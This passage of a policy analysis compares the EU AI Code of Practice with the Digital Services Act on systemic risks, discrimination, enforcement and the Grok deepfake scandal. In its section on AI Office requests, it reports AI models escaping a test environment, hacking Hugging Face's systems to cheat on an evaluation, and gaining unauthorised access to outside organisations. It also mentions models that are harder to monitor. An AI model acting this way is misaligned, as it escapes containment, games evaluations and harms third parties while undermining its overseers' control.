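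A provider only has to consider the sources in this appendix when it analyses the risks on its list, and finding bias does not oblige it to identify discrimination as a risk. Hacker and colleagues therefore overstate the appendix's effect when they write, about hallucinations, that it names risks providers must evaluate.

Hacker and colleagues argue that the Code describes capabilities narrowly. The list of capabilities weakens that argument because it also includes fairly general abilities, like using tools and handling several kinds of input, such as text and images. A provider that wanted to treat discrimination as a systemic risk could point to the entry on fundamental rights and to Alder's ability to run interviews.

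Harmful manipulation is the only specified risk whose description mentions fundamental rights. Samwald and colleagues write that manipulative capabilities could undermine these rights and democratic processes, and they kept the March draft's example of exploiting people because of their protected characteristics. The description would cover a model that tailored a fraud to elderly people, but not a recruitment tool that ranked older applicants lower, because ranking applicants is not an attempt to influence them.

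Providers must also report serious incidents, whether or not they identified the risk beforehand. Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for the initial report, counted from when the signatory learns that its model was involved:

| Deadline | What the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights |
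| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment |

Providers have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, so the longer deadline for rights does not necessarily mean that the drafters thought rights less important. Speed matters most where the authorities may still be able to limit the damage, as when a power grid has failed.

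Learning about a harm is a greater obstacle than the deadline for reporting it. A provider will quickly hear about a failed power grid, but rejected applicants rarely know which model ranked them. Signatories therefore have to search news reports, research papers and incident databases, and tell customers and users how to report problems. They must report if they reasonably suspect that their model caused a breach of the law, but the Code does not specify whether they should wait for a court to confirm the breach. If they do wait, the report could come years after the harm.

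When such a report does come, it can affect later assessments, because a provider must consider serious incidents when listing possible systemic risks. A documented case of discriminatory hiring would make it harder for the provider to reject that risk again.

### Verdicts on the compromise

Members of the European Parliament gave two different verdicts on the final Code in July 2025, and some members gave both. Brando Benifei, who had signed the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* in March, said that negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, quotes him as adding that providers had won "important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code.

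On 16 July, Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired Parliament's working group on the Act, called the Code a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025) reports that they thought it balanced the concerns of industry and civil society despite heavy lobbying. They also asked all providers to sign it in full.

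Yet both joined Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak in a complaint to the Commission. Andrews reports that the group alleged the Commission had allowed public transparency requirements to be removed at the last minute and provisions on assessing and mitigating risk to be weakened. They still believed that the Code narrowed the Act's scope, and they objected that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft while Parliament had not been consulted.

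A politician can think a text is flawed and still want companies to sign it, especially when the alternative is no code at all. So the praise is weak evidence that the parliamentarians had accepted the conditional treatment of discrimination. The complaint, at least as Andrews describes it, was more about transparency and procedure than about any particular risk.

WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) is more positive about the scope. In March, WITNESS had called the definition of systemic risk too narrow and easy to circumvent. It now welcomed a "clearer, more comprehensive approach" and believed the Code would stop providers from ignoring certain risks, though it still thought the drafters had put companies' interests ahead of requests for stronger rights protection. WITNESS is right that a provider can no longer ignore the types of risk in Appendix 1.1, but the provider can still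 consider discrimination and decide that it is not a systemic risk, without testing its model.

Industry groups also objected. Andrews writes that Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, said in a press release that the Code remained too prescriptive and went beyond the Act, although the drafters had streamlined the safety measures. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of Parliament, describes the reactions as mixed. Some large technology companies shared this criticism and others welcomed the changes, while civil society groups acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute page, the chairs wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints".

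The most detailed criticism came a year later from Hacker and colleagues, who also call the result a compromise but find a "fundamental rights gap" in it. They write that rights are "conspicuously absent" from the specified risks, apart from the brief mention under manipulation. They consider this a significant omission because large-scale discrimination and systematic falsehoods could threaten society as seriously as the listed risks. They accept that such risks could still be covered under Measure 2.1, but doubt whether providers and the AI Office will consider them in practice.

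Their criticism is strongest on what happens after a provider has considered a risk. The Code already requires signatories to draw on non-discrimination as an example when they list risks, but they can then reject it without gathering new evidence or giving the AI Office a specific reason. Requiring both would close much of the gap without making discrimination a fifth specified risk, and would take far less work than a full assessment.

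The AI Office can do part of this without amending the Code. Signatories must take into account relevant information that the Office communicates to them, so it could publish research on bias in hiring, lending and other common uses of the most advanced models. A provider that then decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk, without addressing that research, would find it hard to show that it had followed Measure 2.1.

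## How providers and the AI Office have applied the Code

No major signatory lists discrimination, privacy or any other rights harm as a separate systemic risk in its public safety framework. The published frameworks all cover the Code's four specified risks in some form, and the companies that go further add other catastrophic hazards. This is fairly good evidence of the companies' priorities but weak evidence of what they have told the AI Office, because they send it their full frameworks and Model Reports in confidence.

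### Who signed

The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories includes Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds Amazon, Anthropic and Google. Elon Musk's xAI chose to sign only the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It therefore accepted the same procedure for systemic risks as the others, but must show by other means that it follows the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

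Meta refused to sign the Code. ALLAI reports that Meta feared it would hold back AI innovation in Europe, and the marketing news site PPC Land reports that Meta cited legal uncertainties. Meta must still meet Article 55 for any model with systemic risk. Only the Code separates four specified risks from all others, so a company that has not signed cannot rely on that distinction. If it left out discrimination, it would have to justify the omission using only the legal definition of systemic risk. Refusing to sign does not shorten the list of risks a company must address, and could lengthen it if the AI Office reads the definition broadly.

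### Which risks the companies list

The systemic-risk duty began in August 2025, but companies were slow to publish documents written for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared company policies with the Code in November 2025, using OpenAI and Anthropic policies from April and May, before the Code was final. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework that December. OpenAI (2026) announced its own document on 28 May 2026, and xAI (2026) updated its framework on 30 June, about a month before enforcement began.

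The table covers these three companies as well as Google DeepMind (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), Microsoft (*Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026) and Mistral. OpenAI's entry comes from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company presents as the public summary of its framework under the Code. Anthropic's entry comes from a summary it updated in July 2026. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a report to the OECD, Microsoft explains how its framework fits into its other work.

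| Provider | Public framework | Risks listed | Beyond the specified four | Reason for leaving out other risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2026 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | None | No specific reason |
| Anthropic | December 2025, as summarised in July 2026 | The same four, with AI sabotage beside loss of control | None, if sabotage counts as loss of control | No specific reason in the summary |
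| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment | Automated AI research | Severe risks are most likely in the listed areas, and other company practices cover other risks |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | CBRN, cyber, loss of control, harmful manipulation, advanced autonomy | Advanced autonomy | The listed risks need extra governance, and a wider programme covers all models (Microsoft) |
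| xAI | June 2026 | The same four as OpenAI | None | The four are the "principal pathways" to severe or systemic harm |
| Mistral | Apparently none | – | – | – |

Mistral has not necessarily breached the Code by staying silent, because the final version, like the March draft, requires publication only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

Google and Microsoft have both added risks to the Code's four, as the Code allows. Google added models that can do machine-learning research, which it believes could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general. The Code's first draft listed this hazard separately. Microsoft added "advanced autonomy", which, like Google's addition, is close to loss of control. So companies do add risks they think are serious enough, but all the additions made public concern catastrophic hazards.

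xAI's framework includes fundamental rights among the interests that the four risks can affect. For instance, a manipulation campaign might interfere with the right to vote. However, discriminatory hiring has no obvious place in the framework.

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk also fits discrimination poorly. It covers foreseeable risks of "severe harm", including the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The word "including" leaves room for other harms, but biased hiring usually consists of many small decisions rather than a single incident, even when the total harm is large. OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy both the EU Code and a California law on catastrophic risk, which gave it a practical reason to focus on the risks they share.

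### Reasons and model reports

Google gives the fullest explanation for its choice. It says that it considers a wide range of risks, that its early research suggests severe ones are most likely to arise in the areas it lists, and that it continues to look for others. But it does not explain how it judged discrimination, or whether it considers that risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

A more informative document could still be short. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is a template for an imaginary company. The company reviews risks to fundamental rights and society, such as the concentration of power and threats to free expression. It then selects further risks, partly by considering whether they stem from its models' advanced capabilities and how hard they would be to remedy. It promises to publish the risks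 it considered, and its reasons for including or excluding each, in its model documentation. A real company could explain in one paragraph why it included or excluded discrimination.

Such reasons may already exist in the companies' Model Reports to the AI Office. OpenAI publishes details of its assessments in system cards when it launches a model, Anthropic publishes system cards and periodic risk reports, and Google publishes safety reports. These documents don't have to include everything the AI Office receives. They would look the same whether a company had carefully considered discrimination and rejected it as a systemic risk or had mentioned it only in general terms.

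A company is less likely to have identified discrimination as a systemic risk without disclosing it. A fifth risk would need its own acceptance criteria in the company's framework. A public summary could omit those criteria, but the company would gain little by hiding that it had done more than the minimum.

In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from CBRN scenarios "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. It made them anyway to help decide which scenarios deserved the most attention. This bears on the argument that societal harms are too hard to measure, because a provider could make equally rough estimates for hiring discrimination and would have far more data on past cases.

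### What mandatory status changed

Harmful manipulation is the best available test of what happens when the Code requires providers to address a societal harm. Several companies had given it little or no place in their frameworks. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025, three months before the final Code, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its voluntary framework. xAI (2025) organised its December framework around malicious use and loss of control. Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework that month listed cyberattacks, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation.

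By July 2026, all three companies listed it. The Code is the most likely reason, since xAI cites the safety chapter as the source of its categories and OpenAI wrote its document partly to meet the Code. None of the three yet listed discrimination, which the drafters had made conditional.

A provider can list a risk without assessing it thoroughly, however. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, and sets out three tiers for each. It sets out none for manipulation, and says its "exploratory" approach to that risk is still in the early stages of development. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. OpenAI's full framework may include tiers for manipulation, but the public summary does not mention any.

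OpenAI says that monitoring a model after release often works better against influence operations than testing it beforehand. That is reasonable for a campaign whose effect depends on who spreads the messages and where. But Google defines a capability level at which manipulation would need extra safeguards, so providers can both test before release and monitor afterwards.

If the drafters had kept discrimination on the mandatory list, some companies might have given it only a heading and a promise of further research, as OpenAI does with manipulation. The AI Office would still have had a specific requirement to ask them about.

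### Work on bias outside the frameworks

Companies that leave discrimination out of their systemic-risk documents may still work on it. Anthropic studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity separately from its compliance framework, and publishes research on discriminatory outputs and political even-handedness. Google says it addresses risks outside its framework through other practices. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company recently redesigned its internal Responsible AI Standard.

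OpenAI's post on its European work, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), covers model testing, cybersecurity and the labelling of AI-generated content, but not discrimination. A short policy post is unlikely to list everything a company tests, and OpenAI may well report work on discrimination elsewhere.

Under the Code, a provider cannot release a model if the result on an identified risk is unacceptable. A company that finds bias through a voluntary programme can retrain the model, publish the result or still release the model unchanged, and it does not need outside evaluators to check the finding.

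Voluntary research can still affect risk assessments under the Code, since a company that has published evidence of bias in one model will find it harder to dismiss the risk for the next than a company that has never looked for it. The AI Office could reduce the advantage of not looking by asking every provider for the results of its bias tests, including those from outside the systemic-risk framework.

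### What the AI Office has asked about

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Xinhua, the Commission's announcement of enforcement named threats to fundamental rights among the risks to address. But Xinhua's list omits chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, which providers must assess, so it cannot be a precise account of the duty.

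The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen described some of the questions in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen did not name the recipients and said not every provider had received a request, partly because the Commission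 was already in close contact with some.

Virkkunen did not mention discrimination or privacy. The questions about evaluators and monitoring could still produce information about both, since a company might monitor for biased decisions as well as cyberattacks. The requests are not public, and Virkkunen may have left out questions they contained about rights.

Events over the summer explain much of this focus. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that in July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent requests to both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered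 insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

The Commission then became more forceful in public. On 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, as *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports. In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

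The AI Office could also learn about discrimination in other ways. Mätzler reports that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. The last is the most promising for hiring, because a recruitment firm that tests its product and finds a bias it cannot remove could report the underlying model, even if the provider had never tested for that bias.

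### Staff and the ability to check

Stan reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, just before it gained its powers. An equal split among the four specified risks would give each nine people, or about seven if discrimination were added without hiring anyone. The real division of work is surely less tidy, but with so few people, adding a risk noticeably reduces the staff time available for the others.

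The unit also depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French AI safety centre CeSIA pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

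Better verification would help with both kinds of risk. Officials who can run their own tests on a model can check a claim that it refuses to help with a pathogen, and whether its answers change when only a person's name does. The bias test takes much less work and needs no secret information, so even a small unit could run a basic version on each major model without taking many hours from its work on weapons.

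Under a separate part of the Act, the AI Office has worked with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights to draft a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some organisations must carry out before they use high-risk systems. Uuk reports that the Commission is accepting comments on the template until 15 January 2027. Defenders of the narrow list had this kind of division of labour in mind, but the template will not oblige a model's provider to look for bias.

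### Early evidence on dilution and crowding out

The dilution claim is hard to test with this record. No major signatory has publicly added a rights risk such as discrimination to its list, so no company's work on weapons can be compared before and after such an addition. Manipulation offers a partial comparison. OpenAI's summary has detailed tiers for cyber offence and CBRN but an undeveloped section on manipulation, which suggests that a company with a longer list may protect its established work and neglect the newer risk. That would disappoint supporters of a broad list, but the dilution claim is that the established work suffers. The summary gives no figures on staff or testing time, so a small loss in that work would not be visible.

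The Code also gives the AI Office a way to respond if dilution occurs. Measure 8.2 requires providers to give the people responsible for systemic risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. A company that added discrimination to its list of risks and moved half its biosecurity evaluators to cover it would have trouble showing that it had met this requirement. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how to interpret the measure but concentrates on how companies assign responsibility. The AI Office could ask providers how many people and how much computing power they assign to each risk. Those figures would be much better evidence than the published frameworks.

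The record fits the crowding-out claim somewhat better. The known questions about systemic risk concern security, evaluation and loss of control, and none concerns discrimination. In March 2025, The Future Society and Pour Demain asked for fundamental rights to be added to the main list, but according to Uuk's summary, their open letter of autumn 2026 is about cyberattacks and loss of control.

But a regulator that had just learned of several break-ins would investigate them under almost any design, including one that required providers to assess the risk of discrimination. In 2025, critics could still describe loss of control as speculative, and Hugging Face compared it to science fiction, but a year later an escaped AI agent had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The AI Office was responding to harm that had already happened, not neglecting present victims because of a distant scenario.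 It also made many requests about copyright, so it was not working only on catastrophic risks.

A fairer test will come when the AI Office receives a well-documented complaint that a leading model discriminates on a large scale, and has to decide whether to question the provider under Article 55 or leave the matter to other authorities. Meanwhile, rights groups have some influence over the Office's priorities. In November 2026, the forum that advises the Commission on the Act elected Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, a critic of the March draft, as one of its two chairs.

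## The Digital Services Act's broad list of risks and the Grok image case

No major signatory has publicly added a rights risk to its list, so the Code's record cannot show how companies would handle a long mandatory list. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a better test. It places a single duty on the EU's largest platforms to assess risks ranging from illegal content to elections and mental health, and they have done so three times. Their reports are long but mostly shallow. Vague standards and slow enforcement seem to explain this better than the number of risks does, although a category as broad as "fundamental rights" made it easier for platforms to be vague.

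The DSA is only a partial trial of a combined duty because, although it mentions public security and public health, it is not aimed at hazards like nerve agents or loss of control. It can show how well companies assess many societal harms at once, but not whether that work would weaken their tests for catastrophic hazards.

### Four groups of risk under one duty

The duty applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Article 34 names four groups of systemic risk, which Hacker and colleagues summarise:

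- the spread of illegal content, including illegal activities carried out through the service
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

Each platform must consider how its design contributes to these risks, especially its recommender systems, which choose what each user sees. It must then mitigate the risks. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a paper on online advertising, explains that an independent auditor must also check the platform once a year. If the auditor finds deficiencies, the platform must correct them and report how it did so, according to *Doing Audits Right* (2025). Platforms publish both their assessments and the audit reports.

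Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. Under the DSA, a risk does not have to be specific to the most advanced services, so a platform cannot dismiss discrimination because older or smaller platforms discriminate too. A risk also still counts after a more sophisticated competitor appears. The DSA has no condition about the Union market, even though lawmakers based both acts on the same treaty power to harmonise that market.

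The acts also differ in that the DSA addresses harm that spreads from user to user, while the AI Act addresses harm that spreads from a model into the products built on it.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly EU users | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Meaning of systemic risk | Four groups of harm, without a definition | A definition with several conditions |
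| Must the risk be specific to the most advanced services or models? | No | Yes |
| Discrimination | Every covered platform must assess it | A signatory must fully assess it only after identifying it as systemic |
| Acceptable level of risk | The Act sets no criteria | Signatories must define criteria for each identified risk |
| Publication | Assessments and audit reports | Only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |

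The DSA's flexibility has a drawback. Hacker and colleagues review earlier criticism that, without a core definition, the meaning of systemic risk depends on political pressure and on what platforms can negotiate.

### What the platforms assessed

Nineteen services published their first assessments and audits in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) found two basic gaps in them. The platforms had not meaningfully assessed how their design contributed to risk, and they had not reported the data, metrics and methods behind their conclusions.

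Addictive design is a good example, because the DSA specifically tells platforms to address it. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) covered Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Only Google's report explicitly considered that one of the company's services, YouTube, might stimulate behavioural addiction in children. The report described break reminders and limits on autoplay, but neither it nor YouTube's audit explained how anyone had checked that these measures worked. Facebook's 95-page report used the term "problematic use" once.

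In its report, X acknowledged that heavy use of social media might increase the risk of depression, isolation and self-harm. In response, it cited a rule against users promoting suicide or self-harm. That rule may be worthwhile, but it restricts what users can promote and does nothing about heavy use of X's own product.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) examined three rounds of risk assessment reports by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, from 2023 to 2025, for its *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026). The reports ran to around 100 pages or more. The later ones had a clearer structure, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in their content.

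Platforms assessed fundamental rights less carefully than other systemic risks, although the law gives them equal weight. In the first round, most reports had no separate section on rights. By the third, every platform except YouTube had added one, but none covered the full range of rights in the EU's Charter. TikTok listed five rights as the most relevant and rated the remaining risk to fundamental rights as a whole "medium", without explaining how severe or likely the harm to each right was.

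The platforms' assessments were particularly weak on privacy. ECNL found that no platform had meaningfully assessed its own effects on privacy and data protection. YouTube, for instance, considered whether third parties could get users' data, but not how its own profiling and targeted advertising affected users.

There were more figures on illegal content, but not all of them were useful. TikTok reported how many items it had removed proactively, but did not estimate how much illegal content it had missed or how many lawful posts it had removed by mistake. Without those estimates, it is hard to judge whether the system works.

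Some of the missing evidence was in the platforms' own transparency reports. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 51 per cent of the moderation decisions that users complained about (247,357 of 483,750). TikTok restored about 43 per cent of the items in more than 3 million complaints. People are more likely to complain about mistakes, so these figures do not mean that half of all removals were wrong. But a company assessing its effects on freedom of expression should at least have discussed them, and according to ECNL neither company did so properly.

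These reviewers are mostly campaigners for stronger digital rights, and they worked from public reports, which can leave out confidential material. But the Commission has reached similar conclusions in its own cases. Sarah K (2026) describes two of them in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a post for the Center for Countering Digital Hate. In preliminary findings, the Commission called Meta's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary". It also found that the online marketplace Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce instead of examining its own service.

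### Whether breadth made the assessments shallow

The weakness on rights is partly due to how broad the category is. "Fundamental rights" is a single entry in Article 34, but the Charter contains about fifty articles on rights, and few companies would examine every one thoroughly each year. Grouping them allowed TikTok to give one rating to harms as different as surveillance and censorship. Listing rights separately, with entries for discrimination and privacy, would have made that harder.

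Other evidence does not fit this explanation well. The six services in the 2025 review were subject to the same legal list of risks, yet only YouTube was explicitly assessed for addictive effects on children. Temu's failure concerned illegal products, a risk that would come first on even a short list for an online marketplace. The Commission fined Temu €200 million for this failure on 28 May 2026, according to RTP's *Comissão Europeia multa Temu em 200 milhões por riscos para a saúde* (2026).

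A shorter list of risks would not have fixed the gaps in the platforms' reports, because a company that does not have to explain what "medium" risk means can leave it undefined whether it assesses one risk or forty. X sorted risks into three tiers but did not disclose its criteria. ECNL could not find out what the platforms considered an acceptable risk, or how they had measured severity and likelihood. KGI likewise called for consistent definitions and measures in both assessments and audits.

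Official guidance has been slow to fill this gap. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, published a first overview of recurring risks, drawing on platforms' assessments, audits and outside research. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of that overview, argues that the Board needs to examine companies' assessments critically and use more research by academics and civil society.

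Companies also had little to fear from writing a poor risk assessment, since none was fined for one during most of the first three rounds. The Commission issued its first decision finding a breach of the DSA on 5 December 2025, when it fined X €120 million. That fine was for transparency failures, such as a misleading "blue checkmark" and an inadequate advertising archive (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

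The Commission has since begun to supply the missing standards through enforcement. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu's plan for correcting its breach includes a risk analysis tailored to its service, "reliable metrics" for its safeguards, and a check on whether its recommender systems promote illegal goods. The Commission has also started to challenge design directly. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender system, a harm the company cannot easily blame on users.

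The Code of Practice avoids some of the DSA's weaknesses because it has a common testing standard and acceptance criteria, although the criteria for discrimination need not be measurable. If the drafters moved discrimination onto the mandatory list without giving it a few standard tests, some providers would probably report a rating like TikTok's "medium".

### How X missed the risk from Grok

The most serious failure of the DSA's risk assessments so far involved an AI model. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in sexual positions. This took only a short written request, and the images circulated on the platform.

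Estimates of the number of images vary with the kinds of images included. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, based on research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Euronews reported "millions" of non-consensual, sexually explicit images of women and children together.

The company first limited the image tool to subscribers. It then announced measures to stop all users from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, according to PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*. But in June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok.com, and people were openly sharing guides to getting around the limits, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger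 des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which relays a Wired investigation.

Article 34 plainly covered these images because they were illegal content, a form of gender-based violence, harmful to minors and a violation of the privacy of the people shown. A longer or more precise list of risks would therefore have made no difference.

X's mistake was to leave Grok, the product that caused the harm, out of its risk assessments. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) notes that Grok had been available on X since 2024, yet Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed it. The DSA requires platforms to consider their service and its "related systems". Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok was either part of X or a related system, and that X should therefore have included it.

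X also rated the danger far too low. In one report, it called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classified the material's spread as a "low risk item". Its work on protecting minors focused on checking users' ages and controlling children's access to the platform, which cannot protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads.

The duty to publish let an outside researcher discover that Grok was missing. Under the Code, usually only the AI Office could have spotted such an omission.

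### Which law caught the harm

On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation under the DSA into whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk assessment, which platforms must carry out for new functions that could critically affect their risks.

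The case was still undecided in early December, more than ten months later. That is a long wait for the people in the pictures, but it is not unusual under the DSA. The Commission took two years to fine X in its first case against the platform. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot secure meaningful consequences for images of child abuse, whose illegality is hardly in doubt, it will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. The American government is also pressing the Commission to scale back enforcement.

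The AI Act's systemic-risk duty seems to have played little part in the Grok case. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter, but the Commission could not enforce the duty until about seven months after the scandal. Sexual abuse imagery is also outside the Code's four specified risks, so xAI could conclude that such imagery was not a systemic risk.

Even with its full powers, the Commission might have found the duty hard to apply. The model that produced the images would itself have to be in the systemic-risk class, and the risk would have to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Image models well behind the frontier can also make sexualised fakes, so xAI could have argued that its model was no more dangerous than those. The Commission could have replied that Grok made such fakes much easier to produce and more widespread. The same dispute about harm per use and total harm arises with discrimination.

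Yet many of the reported failures were the model provider's responsibility. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an estimated 83.5 million people a month were using Grok by the end of that year. Critics also allege that the company trained the model on abuse material and failed to build "industry-standard guardrails". The DSA can address such failures only indirectly, through the platform's duty to reduce its risks.

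The DSA's coverage also depends on where people use the model. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the DSA can cover AI tools built into large platforms, but not separate nudification apps. Vergnolle's argument about related systems might bring Grok's own website under X's duty, but the Commission has not yet settled what counts as a related system. A duty on the model's provider would avoid this question because it would apply wherever the model was used.

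### Recital 118 and harms from model and platform together

The AI Act allows for some overlap with the DSA. Very large platforms and search engines must already manage risk under the DSA, so recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that they have met its corresponding duties for models built into their services, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

This avoids duplicate work. If a company has tested whether its search engine's chatbot spreads false information about elections, there is little point in making it report the same tests twice. The recital also gives some legal support to the claim that platform law fills part of the gap left by the Code.

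The Grok case exposes a weakness in this arrangement. The recital bases its presumption on the platform being subject to the DSA's rules and does not expressly require the platform to have assessed the model. X was subject to those rules but left Grok out of its reports. On a literal reading, the law could therefore presume that someone had dealt with a risk that X had never examined. A regulator could contest this, since recitals create no obligations of their own and a presumption can be rebutted, but only if it noticed the omission.

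Hacker and colleagues make a broader objection that applies even when both companies do their work. A model's provider may test how often it produces harmful images, and a platform may study how quickly harmful posts spread, but neither test shows what happens when a user can make an image inside a public conversation and share it immediately. They call this a risk of "model-platform integration" and describe Grok as a nearly perfect example.

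An image model can do much more harm on a social platform than in a private tool, even if its error rate is the same. Suppose it complies with 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. In a private tool that receives 10,000 such requests a month, it produces 10 images, and few people may see them. On a platform where users copy each other's successful requests, the number of requests might rise to 10 million a month. The model would then produce 10,000 images, and the recommender system might show each one to thousands of people.

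To address this, Hacker and colleagues propose a "reciprocal" analysis. The platform would reassess each of its DSA risks given the new model, and the provider would reassess the model's risks given the platform's users and recommender system. Together they would also look for dangers that arise only when the model and platform are combined. For bias, this might mean testing the model's outputs for prejudice and checking whether the recommender system concentrates prejudiced outputs on vulnerable groups.

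The proposal is sensible and should be easiest to carry out where one corporate group controls both the model and the platform, as with Grok and X. It would be harder for a platform that rents a model from another company, because each company would have to share information it considers confidential. The two companies would also need a clear rule about who is responsible for the joint assessment, or each could assume the other was doing it.

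The law may instead be moving towards leaving these cases to the DSA. Hacker and colleagues report that the Commission's original proposal for the AI Omnibus would have given advance investigations of such combined services exclusively to its DSA team. That would make one team responsible, but the team would need expertise in testing models as well as platforms.

### A separate ban on nudification tools

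Lawmakers responded to the scandal with a separate ban. On 7 May 2026, negotiators agreed to include in the AI Omnibus a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

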